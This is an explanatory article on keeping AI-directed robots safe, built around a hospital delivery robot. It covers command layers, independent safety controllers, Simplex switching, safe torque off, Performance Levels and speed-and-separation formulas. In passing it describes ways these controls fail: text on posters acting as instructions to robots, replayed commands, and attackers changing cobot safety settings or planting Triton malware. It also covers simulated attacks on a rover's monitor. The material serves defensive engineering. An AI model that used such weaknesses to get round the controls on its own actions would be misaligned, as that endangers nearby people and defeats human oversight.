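# Command envelopes for AI-controlled robots: independent safety controllers, motion limits, emergency stops and replay protection

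## From an AI model's output to a moving robot

AI models now direct robots that carry objects, tidy rooms and load dishwashers. The model takes in camera images and an instruction in ordinary words, and outputs a plan or a movement. Between the model and the motors there is normally a command layer, conventional software that checks the model's proposed actions and passes on the ones it accepts. A separate safety controller monitors the robot and can slow or stop it whatever the model outputs.

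Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson use "physical AI" to mean any AI that acts directly in the physical world, including drones, driverless cars, robot arms, wheeled robots and legged robots. They worry most that physical actions are often irreversible. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point by noting that a content filter can catch a chatbot's bad sentence but cannot take back a robot's movement. Checks therefore have to happen before or during the motion.

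### A hospital robot

Consider a wheeled hospital robot with one arm. Its top speed is 1 m/s, a little below walking pace. It brakes at 2 m/s², so stopping from full speed takes half a second and 25 cm. Its effective moving mass, the mass that counts in a collision, is 60 kg. The AI model that directs it runs on a server elsewhere in the building and sends it commands over Wi-Fi.

The AI model controlling a robot commonly runs on a computer outside the robot. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) compares the hardware behind the main vision-language-action models, which are neural networks that take camera images and instructions in words and output robot movements. Wherever the developers named their hardware, it was a desktop or data-centre graphics processor or a cloud service. Small processors on the robot appeared only in split systems, where they handled the lesser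 share of the computing. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes one exception, a Google DeepMind model that runs locally for places where the network is slow or absent.

A real hospital would also have to check the terms of use. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the model card for a model that plans robot tasks, tells users not to use the company's robotics models for safety-critical work, and the first example it lists is healthcare.

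### One instruction, layer by layer

A nurse puts a box on the robot's tray and says, "Take this medicine to room 101."

The AI model has to turn this into steps: leave the nurses' station, drive down the corridor, stop at the right door, pick up the box, and hand it over. Some systems divide this work between two models. In the Google DeepMind system that Parada describes, a reasoning model plans the steps and tracks progress, and a vision-language-action model converts each step into motor control. Either way, each output is small, such as "drive forward along the corridor at 0.6 m/s" or a short series of arm positions.

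The command layer receives that proposal and can check whether the sender was entitled to order the action, whether the message is recent, and whether this robot may move at that speed on a ward. Software agents already work in a similar way. Xu (2026), in *AI Agent Systems*, describes a loop in which the model proposes an action, a validator checks it, and only then does the system execute it. Ando, in *A Roadmap for Physical AI Foundation Models in Robotics*, applies the idea to robots and argues that engineers should treat a model's output as "a proposal, not a command". Ando's paper is a design proposal without experiments, but it matches the advice of at least one developer. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) recommends a reasoning model for judging whether a task is safe, low-level controllers for balance, force and collision avoidance, and hardware-specific safety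 mechanisms.

The motion controller converts the accepted command into a speed for each wheel and a position for each arm joint. It repeatedly reads the wheel and joint sensors, compares the readings with these targets and corrects the difference. Many engineers still write this layer by hand, but it can also be a neural network. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a humanoid robot in which a network trained on human motion replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code for balance and coordination. The layers below the AI model are therefore not always simple and predictable.

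The last stage is the motor drives, the electronics that set the current in each motor. The safety controller is separate from this chain and has its own connections to the sensors that detect people and to the circuit that cuts motor power.

### From seconds to microseconds

The layers run at very different speeds. In the top layer, RT-2, the first vision-language-action model, produced one to three outputs a second, according to Kadam and Parsa. A later model, π0, needs 73 milliseconds to produce a batch of actions when it runs on the robot and 86 milliseconds over Wi-Fi. The first Gemini Robotics model takes about 250 milliseconds end to end. The developers used different hardware and measured different things, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they place the model's cycle somewhere between a tenth of a second and a second.

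That is too slow to steer a moving machine. In *Leap-VLA*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) estimate that the meaning of a scene (which objects are there, roughly where they are and what the task needs) changes about once a second, but a robot needs 20 to 50 corrections a second to react to contact and drift. To deal with this, the model usually outputs a "chunk", a short sequence of future actions that the robot carries out before the model supplies the next chunk.

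The drawback of chunks is that the robot acts on an old image. In *WB-WAM* (2026), a humanoid robot executes 20 steps at 20 steps a second before the model plans again from a new image. A hospital robot on the same schedule would travel a metre at top speed before its model planned again. In simulated manipulation tasks, Yang and colleagues found that a policy's success rate fell from 97.5% with matched timing to 61.4% when its scene information was refreshed only every two seconds. Training the policy to account for the age of that information brought the rate back to 95.5%.

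However, task success is a weak guide to safety. Kadam and Parsa also describe AsyncVLA, a navigation system that runs the large model on a remote workstation and a small adapter on the robot, and tolerates communication delays of up to six seconds. Among pedestrians, it reached its goal without a collision in 85% of trials. That rate is good for navigation research but far too low for a hospital ward.

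Control loops run much faster the further they are below the model. In *WB-WAM*, a tracking controller runs 50 times a second and a further loop sends motor commands 500 times a second. Figure reports 200 joint targets and 1,000 actuator commands a second for its humanoid. A commercial arm accepts commands and returns measurements 1,000 times a second, according to Franka Robotics' *Franka Control Interface Overview*. Control inside the motor drives is faster still, typically 20,000 to 100,000 cycles a second according to Bihler (2019) in *Robotic Demands to On Board Data Processing*.

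The table below shows how far the hospital robot travels during each of these cycles at 1 m/s. For the command layer, it uses the range Ando assigns to checking proposals, and for the safety controller, the range Ando assigns to stop functions on the robot.

| Layer | Its part in the delivery | Typical cycle | Travel in one cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model, planning | Splits the delivery into steps | 1 s or longer | 1 m or more |
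| AI model, movement | Outputs the next short sequence of actions | 0.1 to 1 s | 10 cm to 1 m |
| Command layer | Accepts or rejects each proposal | Milliseconds to seconds | Millimetres or more |
| Motion controller | Sets wheel speeds and joint positions | 1 to 20 ms | 1 mm to 2 cm |
| Motor drives | Set the current in each motor | 0.01 to 0.05 ms | Under 0.1 mm |
| Safety controller | Monitors people, speed and stop buttons | Up to tens of ms | Up to a few cm |

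If a patient stepped out of a doorway and the robot relied on a model with a 250-millisecond cycle to detect them, it could travel 25 cm before it began braking. A gap in Wi-Fi coverage would add to that distance. Ando therefore concludes that general reasoning can run far from the robot, where there is more computing power and more time, but the final authority to stop must be on the robot itself.

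### Two meanings of "envelope"

Engineers use the word "envelope" for two things. A command envelope is the structured wrapper around an instruction. It specifies who sent the instruction, which robot it is for, what it permits and how long it is valid. Operating limits, which many engineers call the "operating envelope" or "safety envelope", are the bounds on speed, force, position and distance from people that a robot must stay within, regardless of the commands it receives.

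On the hospital robot, a command envelope might permit one drive to room 101 and expire seconds later. The robot's operating limit of 1 m/s does not expire, so it still applies between messages, during a network failure and when a technician steers the robot by hand. A command envelope may also carry its own speed limit, such as 0.3 m/s past an open door. That limit can slow the robot further but cannot let it exceed its operating limits.

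A command can be acceptable when its envelope is not, and the reverse. An order to drive to room 101 at 0.5 m/s is well within the operating limits, but it is still wrong if it came from a visitor's phone. The ward's own system could also send a valid envelope containing a command for 3 m/s, which exceeds those limits.

### Safety and security

In engineering, safety means protection from faults and accidents, while security means protection from attackers. A failure of either could cause a 60 kg hospital robot to hit a patient in a corridor. If a worn sensor reports half the robot's true speed and the robot overshoots a doorway, that is a safety problem. A security problem arises when someone on the hospital's network records a genuine "drive forward" message and sends it again an hour later.

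Engineers can estimate how often a relay sticks from records of past failures. They can't predict the next attack this way, because an attacker chooses the moment and the weakness, and may use the same weakness on every robot of one type within the same hour. AI models also give attackers more weaknesses to choose from. Li and colleagues list camera images, the wording of instructions and the robot's sense of its own joint positions as routes of attack. Alt and colleagues cite trials on real robots in which text on posters and bags worked as an instruction.

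Standards have mostly treated safety and IT security separately. ISO 13849-1 is a widely used international standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls. DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a guide from the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, notes that the standard leaves out IT security but acknowledges that security can affect safety functions. For example, if an attacker changes the speed threshold in a safety controller, the controller will still work without faults but will enforce the wrong threshold. European law is bringing the two subjects closer together. Lundteigen's *Machine Safety* (2026) explains that the new Machinery Regulation, which replaces the current directive on 20 January 2027, has rules on both AI and cybersecurity.

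### Functional safety and Performance Levels

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control system working correctly when needed. Designers start by identifying a hazard, something that can cause harm, such as a moving robot in a corridor full of patients. They then estimate the risk. In the method Lundteigen sets out, the risk depends on how severe the injury could be, how often people are exposed, how likely the dangerous event is, and whether people could get out of the way, which patients with walking frames often can't.

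If a risk is too high and changing the basic design cannot remove it, the designers may add a safety function, which is a specific protective action with a stated reliability. One for the hospital robot might read, "If the scanner detects a person inside the protected zone while the robot is moving, bring the robot to a standstill within 0.7 seconds." According to DGUV, the 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 requires designers to specify details including the event that triggers the function, the reaction, the permitted response time, what happens if the power fails and the conditions for restarting.

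Reliability here means the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour (PFH). A failure is dangerous if it leaves the function unable to protect anyone, such as when a scanner no longer detects people. A scanner fault that only stops the robot unnecessarily is a nuisance and doesn't count. ISO 13849-1 sorts the rates into five Performance Levels, from a (least reliable) to e (most reliable). The bands below are from Lundteigen. The last column applies the upper edge of each band to a fleet of 10,000 robots, each working 4,000 hours a year.

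| Performance Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Fleet failures per year at the upper edge |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 4,000 |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 400 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 120 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 40 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 4 |

The level applies to the whole safety function, from the sensor through the logic to the device that cuts the power. Designers usually add up the failure rates of the parts. If the scanner fails dangerously at 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, the safety controller at 10⁻⁷ and the power cut-off at 2 × 10⁻⁷ (invented but plausible figures), the total is 6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is in the band for level d. Because the rates add, a better controller cannot bring the total below the scanner's own rate. Designers must also meet the standard's separate requirements for guarding against mistakes in specification and software.

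At a rate of 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, a robot running 4,000 hours a year would have one about every 250 years. A fleet of 10,000 such robots would have about 40 dangerous failures of that one function each year (10⁻⁶ × 4,000 × 10,000). A failure injures someone only if a person is in the robot's path while the function is out of action, nothing else stops the robot, and the person can't step aside. How many of the 40 failures cause an injury depends largely on how soon somebody, or an automatic self-test, detects the fault.

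The rate also leaves out harm that no safety function was meant to prevent. The robot could deliver the wrong medicine to room 101 even if its scanner, controller and brakes all worked correctly. Alt and colleagues similarly argue that existing safety standards cover only immediate harm on impact and would miss, for example, a robot handing a knife to a toddler.

There is also no established way to give the AI model its own Performance Level. DGUV points out that the software section of ISO 13849-1 contains no specific requirements for software that uses AI. Developers do train their models to be careful around people. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports that the model halted a humanoid robot when a person came near and resumed only once the area was clear. But Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes the ability of the company's models to stop for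 people as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". Such a stop may well prevent accidents, but a designer who has to show that the hospital robot meets level d cannot count it.

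## Safety controllers that work independently of the AI

A safety controller is meant to keep working when the AI model is wrong, frozen or under an attacker's control. Running the controller on separate hardware does not guarantee this. If anyone who can log in to the AI model's server can also change the speed limit stored in the controller, an attacker who breaks into the server can raise that limit.

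A safety controller is independent of the AI if no fault on the AI side, and no attacker who has taken over that side, can stop it from doing its job. Engineers can check this by examining each thing the two sides might share. The table applies this check to the hospital robot, assuming its AI model runs on board.

| Shared item | How sharing it could remove the protection |
|---|---|
| Processor | The AI software freezes the computer, and the safety checks freeze with it |
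| Power supply | The arm lifts a heavy box, the voltage dips, and the safety controller resets while the wheels are still turning |
| Sensors | A smear on one camera hides a patient from both sides |
| Software | One bug in a common operating system crashes both sides |
| Configuration | One map file sets both the route and the protected zones, so an error in the map shrinks the zones |
| Right to change settings | Someone who steals the AI system's password raises the speed limit |

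Some sharing between the AI and the safety controller is safe. The two sides of the hospital robot use the same battery, but if it goes flat, spring-loaded brakes close and the robot stops. The safety controller can also send its scanner readings to the AI model. If that connection is one-way, the model cannot corrupt the readings. However, a dirty scanner would still leave both sides without reliable data.

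### Why two copies or two designs are not enough

Redundancy means using two or more copies of the same part, while diversity means using different designs for the same job. Both make a safety controller more reliable, but neither makes it independent of the AI, because the copies or designs can still fail together if they share a cause of failure.

Suppose the hospital robot has two identical circuits for cutting motor power, and either one is enough to stop it. Each fails dangerously at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, and a self-test every 24 hours finds any failure and takes the robot out of service. If the failures are unrelated, both circuits fail between the same two tests at a rate of about (10⁻⁵)² × 24, or 2.4 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. Now suppose 2% of failures have a cause that disables both circuits, such as a leaking coolant pipe. That adds 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, about 80 times as much. These rates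 are invented, but with two circuits, shared causes usually account for most of the remaining risk, so adding a third barely helps.

Software is the extreme case, because identical copies contain identical bugs. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, point out that running the same program on several computers and taking a majority vote does not protect against a design error, because all the computers make the same mistake. *GURU* (2026), a proposal for supervising AI agents in engineering work, cites a review of digital controls in nuclear plants in which software faults common to every copy were the main shared-cause concern. The established defence against such faults in nuclear plants is diversity.

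Diverse programs can still share errors. Jack Ganssle, who writes about embedded systems, describes an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers each write a program from the same requirements. They ran a million tests on each version. Many versions failed in exactly the same way on the same inputs, and Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independent errors at the 99% confidence level. They attached many caveats and limited their conclusion to the problem they had set. Shared errors can arise because some inputs are difficult for everyone and because the programmers all work from one specification. If the specification for the hospital robot didn't mention that laser scanners often miss glass doors, two teams could write quite different programs that both let the robot drive into one.

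Sha and colleagues proposed a looser kind of diversity, which they call analytic redundancy. Two systems are analytically redundant if both meet the same essential requirements, even though their outputs differ. Their example is the oxygen mask on an airliner, which is a poor substitute for a pressurised cabin but will also keep the passengers alive. Such a backup can be much simpler than the system it backs up, so engineers are more likely to build it correctly.

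### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha's Simplex architecture is built on that idea. Sha and colleagues developed it so that factories could replace control software without shutting down, even if the new software had bugs. Sha set out the general principle in "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" (2001). Simplex is now a standard pattern for supervising controllers that nobody can fully verify, including neural networks.

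Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with a sorting example. Suppose you have a slow sorting program that you have proved correct and a fast one that you haven't. You can still use the fast one if you let it rearrange the list but not add, delete or alter any item, and then check that the result is in order, which takes much less work than sorting. If the check fails or the fast program takes too long, you use the slow one, so the output is always correct, however bad the fast program is.

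A robot's movements are harder to check, because there is usually no way to tell whether "drive forward at 0.8 m/s" is the correct command. Simplex applies an easier test by checking whether the simple controller could still bring the robot to safety after the robot carries out the command. It rejects any command that fails this test and allows any that passes, even if the command is a silly one.

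Crenshaw (2008), in *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, a dissertation that Sha supervised, breaks each cycle into steps:

1. Sensor readings go into a model of the machine and its surroundings, which estimates the current state, such as position and speed.
2. The high-performance controller and the simple controller each calculate a command from that estimate.
3. A decision module checks whether the machine will stay recoverable. If so, it picks the high-performance command. If not, it picks the simple one.
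4. The chosen command goes to the motors and back into the model, so that the next prediction takes it into account.

On the hospital robot, the simple controller only needs to brake. Suppose the robot is driving towards a wall at 1 m/s, the decision module runs every 0.1 seconds, and the sensors and brakes respond instantly. The robot needs 25 cm to stop and covers 10 cm in each cycle. At 40 cm from the wall, one more cycle would leave 30 cm, which is enough, so the AI model keeps control. At 30 cm, one more cycle would leave only 20 cm, so the decision module brakes immediately and the robot stops 5 cm from the wall.

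Without the prediction, the module would compare only the current distance, 30 cm, with the required 25 cm and let the robot continue. At the next check the robot would be 20 cm from the wall. It would brake but still hit the wall at about 0.45 m/s.

For a machine with more complicated movements, engineers calculate the recoverable states in advance. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* for a rod that a motorised arm balances upright. The state **x** consists of two angles and the speeds at which they change. They computed a matrix P such that the simple controller can recover the rod from any state where **x**ᵀP**x** < 1. The value of **x**ᵀP**x** serves as an instability index, with 0 meaning perfectly balanced. The simple controller takes over when the index reaches 1 and hands back control only once it has dropped below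 0.1. The gap between the two thresholds stops the system from switching rapidly between controllers.

They acknowledge that their guarantee holds only if the monitor predicts the state one step ahead, whereas their monitor checks the current state to save computing time. They argue that the calculated region is much smaller than the true one, and they never saw the rod pass the point of no return in their experiments. That is reasonable evidence for a laboratory rod but weak evidence for a robot around patients.

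Simplex also does not require the two controllers to be equally capable, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses. The hospital robot's simple controller does not have to be able to deliver medicine. The capabilities a backup needs depend on the machine. An airliner can't brake to a halt in mid-air, so its backup has to be able to fly. According to Sha, the Boeing 777 has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747, which had been in use for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle.

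Simplex is a rule for switching control, and it does not by itself make the simple part independent. Sha says designers have to verify that faults in the complex part cannot corrupt the simple part, that the simple part always runs on time, and that it works correctly despite the expected faults. Sha and colleagues also have the safety part control communication between the untrusted software and everything else, possibly including the sensors and motors. An AI model connected directly to the wheels could turn them even after the decision module rejected its command.

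Sensor faults are harder to deal with. Crenshaw notes that a faulty sensor would have defeated an early Simplex prototype, because the decision module would have been checking the wrong state. Crenshaw had a similar problem on a test track, where model cars located by an overhead camera system sometimes collided. The fix was to make the camera system more accurate and have it report a confidence level for each position, so that a car stopped when its location was uncertain.

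### Two channels and safe torque off

Industrial robots usually use dedicated hardware for the last step, stopping the motors. This hardware commonly has two channels, or separate paths from the sensor to the motor, and either one can stop the robot on its own.

On the hospital robot, the laser scanner would have two outputs, both switched on while the protected zone is empty. Two wires carry these signals to the safety controller, where two processors each evaluate them and compare results. Two more wires connect the controller to the motor drives. The robot can move only while the signals are on, so a cut wire or a dead processor stops it. If the two channels disagree for more than a fraction of a second, the safety controller stops the robot and keeps it stopped until someone has dealt with the fault. The hardware also detects wires that are stuck on by sending test pulses too short for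 the motors to react to.

The wires connect to a drive function called safe torque off. A robot's electric motors turn only while the drive switches current through their windings in the right pattern. Safe torque off blocks the signals that control this switching, so the motors cannot produce torque (turning force), whatever speed the AI model or the motion controller commands. The rest of the drive stays on, so the robot keeps track of its joint positions and can restart quickly. Safe torque off is a standard part of robot safety documentation, and Epson's *Robot Controller Safety Function Manual* (2025) has a section on it.

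Safe torque off does not slow the robot, though. A wheeled robot moving at 1 m/s would roll on, and an arm holding a box would sag under its own weight. Designers therefore combine it with spring-applied brakes that engage when power is lost, and often have the drives slow the robot before removing torque.

The two channels mainly protect against random hardware faults such as a broken wire or a welded relay. Both processors often run the same program with the same settings, so if a technician enters 20 cm for a protected zone that should be 200 cm, both channels will use 20 cm and comparing them will not reveal the mistake.

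### A limit checker on the same computer

Suppose a developer moves the hospital robot's AI model to an onboard computer and adds a small program to the same computer that rejects any speed above 1 m/s. This is cheap and would catch most of the model's mistakes. The checker is a useful part of the command layer, but it isn't a safety controller, because it shares a processor, a power supply and an operating system with the model. If the model uses up the memory, the operating system may shut the checker down. If the whole computer freezes, nothing is left to send a stop command, and the robot depends on a timeout in the motor drives. Anyone who gains full control of the computer can also delete the checker.

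*A runtime that sits between an LLM and physical actuation*, a robotics forum post by Julio, presents xZane, a program that compares each action an AI model proposes with limits the installer has declared. Julio has run it with models from several companies on a small wheeled robot, a robot vacuum and a television. A further layer reacts only to live sensor readings, and Julio says that neither the model nor xZane can override it. Julio does not specify whether this layer has its own processor. If it doesn't, a crash in the computer it shares could disable it. The design also keeps the machine's own certified stop, which can be independent even if all the layers above it share one computer.

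Nesti and colleagues tried a stronger version on a single chip. They used a hypervisor, software that divides one computer into virtual machines, each with its own processor cores and memory. The neural network ran in one virtual machine and the safety monitor in another, and only the monitor's virtual machine could control the motors. They accept the shared chip because a second computer adds size, weight and power consumption that a small robot may not be able to support.

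They tested this in a corridor on a wheeled rover with a top speed of about 3 m/s. They defined three zones around the rover. An obstacle in the outer zone capped the speed at 1.5 m/s, one in the middle zone capped it at 1 m/s, and one in the inner zone stopped the rover until a person acknowledged the stop. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within one 100-millisecond scanner cycle. The researchers also simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands to as much as 2 m/s. The monitor cut the speed near walls, and the rover finished the course.

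The design does well on some rows of the table and badly on others. The two sides had separate cores, memory and network connections, and the side with the motors had no internet access. But they shared the chip, the hypervisor and one laser scanner, so a scanner fault could give both sides wrong data. In the balancing-rod experiment the safety side ran a small real-time operating system, but on the rover both sides ran Ubuntu Linux and the same robotics software, ROS 2, so one bug could affect both. The attack sent excessive speeds through a channel that the researchers had built for the purpose, so it tested whether the monitor can handle bad commands but not whether an attacker could break through the hypervisor.

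### When an attacker can change the safety settings

Separate safety hardware does not help if an unauthorized person can reconfigure it. In 2017, researchers at the security company IOActive showed that a remote attacker could change the safety settings of a Universal Robots arm, built to work beside people, and disable its emergency functions (SecurityWeek, *Researchers Demo Remote Hacking of Industrial Cobots*, 2017).

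The manufacturer had not fixed the flaws when that article appeared. The following year, a US government advisory, CISA's *Universal Robots Robot Controllers* (2018), repeated the company's advice, which was mostly to keep the arm away from untrusted people and networks. Universal Robots' *Secure setup of UR cobots* describes settings the company has since added, available from version 5.10 of the arm's software, that restrict which computers may connect and turn off unused network services. Owners have to take many of the security steps themselves, including changing the default password. The arms now leave the factory with their network ports closed.

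Universal Robots' *Safety Notice* (March 2026) warned that in software versions 5.17.0 to 5.25.0, some network services were running although the screen showed them as disabled. Some of these services also accepted remote commands while a person was operating the arm by hand at close range. The company found the problem in its own testing and had no reports of it from customers. It rated the probability of harm as low because the owner would first have to open the ports. Version 5.25.1 fixes the problem, along with a separate critical flaw that, according to Universal Robots, could let an attacker on the network take over the controller. The company's *Cybersecurity Hardening Guidelines* also warn that some of the arm's interfaces cannot authenticate or encrypt messages. The arm is much better protected than it was in 2017, but its security still depends heavily on the owner's network.

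Another defence is to monitor the safety settings with separate hardware. A checksum is a short number calculated from a set of data, and it almost always changes if any of the data change. Universal Robots' *BEHCO Checksum Utility* page advertises an add-on that lets external hardware monitor the checksum of an arm's safety settings. On the hospital robot, a separate device could keep the motors disabled unless the checksum matched the one a technician had approved. This works only if the attacker doesn't also control the software that reports the checksum.

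Also in 2017, attackers planted malware, now known as Triton, in the safety controller of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The controller was a separate device with redundant processors, meant to shut the plant down in an emergency. The plant shut down safely after a consistency check between the processors failed, and investigators then found the malware. Redundancy helped mainly because the attackers had made a mistake, since a change that loaded correctly into every processor would have passed the check.

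Both cases depend on the right to change settings, the last row of the table. A designer of the hospital robot could have the safety controller accept new settings only after someone turns a physical key at the robot, and block all changes while the robot is moving. The AI model's server needs to read the robot's current limits so it can plan within them, but it never needs permission to change them.

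### AI and safety on one chip: NVIDIA Halos

Robot makers have an incentive to put AI and safety computing on one module, which costs less and takes up less space than two. NVIDIA, which makes many of the processors that run AI models, launched Halos for Robotics in 2026. It combines the IGX Thor computing module with an operating system, example safety applications and an inspection service.

In addition to a hypervisor, NVIDIA describes a "safety island" on the chip, a section with its own power, clocks, inputs and outputs that is physically isolated from the part that runs the AI models. The chip also has more than 22,000 mechanisms for detecting its own faults, which report to the safety island and to a separate safety microcontroller. For the main processor, NVIDIA offers a version that uses a hypervisor to run AI software under Linux and safety software under QNX, a real-time operating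 system with a long record in certified products. Unlike on the rover, the two sides can therefore have different operating systems. They still share a chip, so overheating or physical damage could affect both, and designers would have to show that the robot stops if that happens.

NVIDIA's certifications cover less than a quick reading of its material suggests. It calls the safety island "SIL 3 capable". Safety Integrity Level (SIL) is a reliability scale similar to the Performance Levels, and SIL 3 corresponds roughly to level e. "Capable" means that a designer could use the island in a safety function that reaches SIL 3, not that any particular robot has done so. NVIDIA says that the base operating system is certified to automotive safety standards. Its *Robotics Safety* page describes the hardware as both "certifiable" and "certified", and refers readers to third-party documents for the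 exact configuration and scope. NVIDIA's accredited laboratory can inspect how a customer has integrated the parts, but the customer must then have an outside agency certify the finished robot.

Other parts are still at an early stage. The operating system for robots is in early access, and NVIDIA says that its robotics middleware is not yet for safety applications. Agility, a humanoid robot maker, is building the module into the system that detects people around its robot Digit, but that system does not yet have final certification. The best-developed example, an autonomous forklift that loads trailers, is a "safety concept" that the testing company TÜV Rheinland has inspected. A forklift in daily use would need more than this endorsement of its design.

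### Assurance against needless stops

The forklift also shows why some engineers want the AI and the safety system to interact more. A forklift's safety scanner can mistake cargo and trailer walls for obstacles, so the forklift slows to a crawl or stops inside a trailer. NVIDIA's design uses cameras in the building to track people and vehicles. It temporarily mutes the forklift's safety system when the forklift is inside the trailer and the cameras detect nobody in the loading area, and turns it back on as soon as a worker enters the area.

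Needless stops are a drawback of safety controllers. One reply to Julio's post reports that a different safety check fired in about 4% of harmless runs. At that rate, a hospital robot making 50 deliveries a day would stop needlessly twice a day. Medicine would arrive late, and staff fed up with a blocked corridor may look for ways to switch the protection off. A safety controller with one scanner can't distinguish a patient from a laundry cart, even when the AI model can, as it often does.

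Separating the safety controller from the AI keeps it small enough to trust. It has few inputs and a short program, so engineers can test it thoroughly and estimate how often it fails. Each input from the AI side adds failure modes that they must also understand. In NVIDIA's design, muting the forklift's scanner makes the cameras, the network and a neural network part of the safety function, and their failure rates add up. To guard against some of these failures, NVIDIA runs the module that makes the final decision on the safety island, discards old camera events, and uses a monitor to turn the forklift's own protection back on if a camera fails or the lighting changes too much. But if the neural network misses a worker under normal conditions, the scanner that might have detected that worker is muted. NVIDIA's statement that safety and productivity "are no longer in tension" is therefore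 too strong.

Simplex takes control away from the AI too early when the calculated recovery region is smaller than the true one. This causes some needless stops, which engineers can remove without having to trust the AI. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) reduces the problem for a wheeled robot that follows a path. The method calculates recovery regions in advance for many operating conditions, and the decision module assembles the region that fits the current ones. The module can also choose between several verified backup controllers. On a physical robot, the system stayed safe under injected faults and successfully supervised a neural network. The decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, under 10% of the control cycle.

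For the stops that remain, it matters whether the AI's information would increase or reduce protection. If the hospital robot's model recognises a child and requests a larger protected zone, the safety controller can enlarge the zone without relying on the model to be right, because the worst outcome is an unnecessary stop. If the model identifies the object ahead as a laundry cart and requests a smaller zone, a mistake could injure a patient. Information used to reduce protection has to be as reliable as the protection itself, and an AI model has no Performance Level to demonstrate that reliability.

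This kind of dependence can enter a design without a physical connection. Nesti and colleagues made their rover's side zones smaller than its front zone because the corridor was only about two metres wide and larger zones would have caused many false stops. They considered this safe partly because the neural network could not command more than 1 m/s. Their simulated attack then doubled that figure. The rover did not hit anything, but the design of the side zones had relied on an assumed speed limit for the component they were supposed to guard against.

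A compromise is to let the AI relax the protection only within a fixed limit that it cannot change. The hospital robot's safety controller could accept a smaller protective zone from the model, but cap the speed at 0.3 m/s while that zone is in use. At that speed the robot can stop in just over 2 cm, so if the model has misclassified a patient as a laundry cart, the likely result is a slow bump rather than a full-speed collision.

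## Limits on speed, force and distance

The hospital robot's stopping distance is longer than its braking distance, because the robot keeps moving until a sensor detects the obstacle and the brakes engage. If the obstacle is a patient, they may also be walking towards the robot in the meantime. An operating limit has to allow for both movements, so it usually starts from a formula for how far the robot and the patient can move before the robot stops.

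### Stopping before a wall

Suppose the robot drives at speed v towards a wall at distance d. Let τ be the total delay between the moment a sensor could first detect the wall and the moment the brakes engage, and let a be the deceleration. The robot covers vτ during the delay. Braking then takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, which adds v²/(2a). The robot stops in time if

vτ + v²/(2a) ≤ d

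Solving for v gives the highest safe speed:

v = √(a²τ² + 2ad) − aτ

The table applies this to the hospital robot, which brakes at 2 m/s², when it is 0.25 m from a wall.

| Delay τ | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|
| None | 1.00 m/s |
| 0.1 s | 0.82 m/s |
| 0.25 s | 0.62 m/s |
| 0.6 s | 0.36 m/s |
| 1 s | 0.24 m/s |

Better brakes raise the safe speed much more when the delay is short. Doubling the deceleration to 4 m/s² would raise the safe speed at a 0.1-second delay from 0.82 to 1.07 m/s. At a 0.6-second delay, the same brakes would raise it only from 0.36 to 0.39 m/s, because the robot uses up most of the 25 cm before it starts braking.

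Safety checks add to the delay too. Li and colleagues warn that a slow check can make a correct decision useless when milliseconds matter. If the command layer took an extra 0.1 seconds to check each movement, the safe speed would fall from 0.82 to 0.68 m/s. Slow checks, such as asking a second AI model whether a delivery makes sense, should therefore run before the robot sets off.

The formula must use the lowest deceleration the robot might achieve, not the usual one. If a wet floor halves the usual deceleration to 1 m/s², a robot that approaches at 0.82 m/s with a 0.1-second delay hits the wall at about 0.58 m/s.

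The command layer and the safety controller can both enforce the speed limit v. The command layer can recalculate v in every cycle and lower any command that exceeds it. The safety controller measures the actual wheel speed and stops the robot if it is too high. It usually uses a few fixed thresholds, which are easier to verify than a continuous calculation. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* describes one such function in ISO 10218-2:2025, the current standard for industrial robot installations. Each installation needs a "reduced speed" of at most 250 mm/s, and the default reliability for enforcing it is Performance Level d.

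### Keeping clear of people

Unlike a wall, a person can walk towards the robot while it brakes. Speed and separation monitoring is the method of keeping enough distance for the robot to stop before the two meet. Its formula comes from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that share a workspace with people, which ISO 10218-2:2025 has since absorbed. The required distance is

S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

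where

- S_h is how far the person can walk before the robot has stopped
- S_r is how far the robot travels before it starts braking
- S_s is the robot's braking distance
- C is how far a hand or foot can enter the monitored area before the sensor detects it
- Z_d is the possible error in the person's measured position
- Z_r is the possible error in the robot's own position.

Few sensors measure a person's walking speed reliably, so designers assume a speed. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* (Bricher and Müller, 2025) gives 1.6 m/s, or 2.0 m/s when the person is within half a metre.

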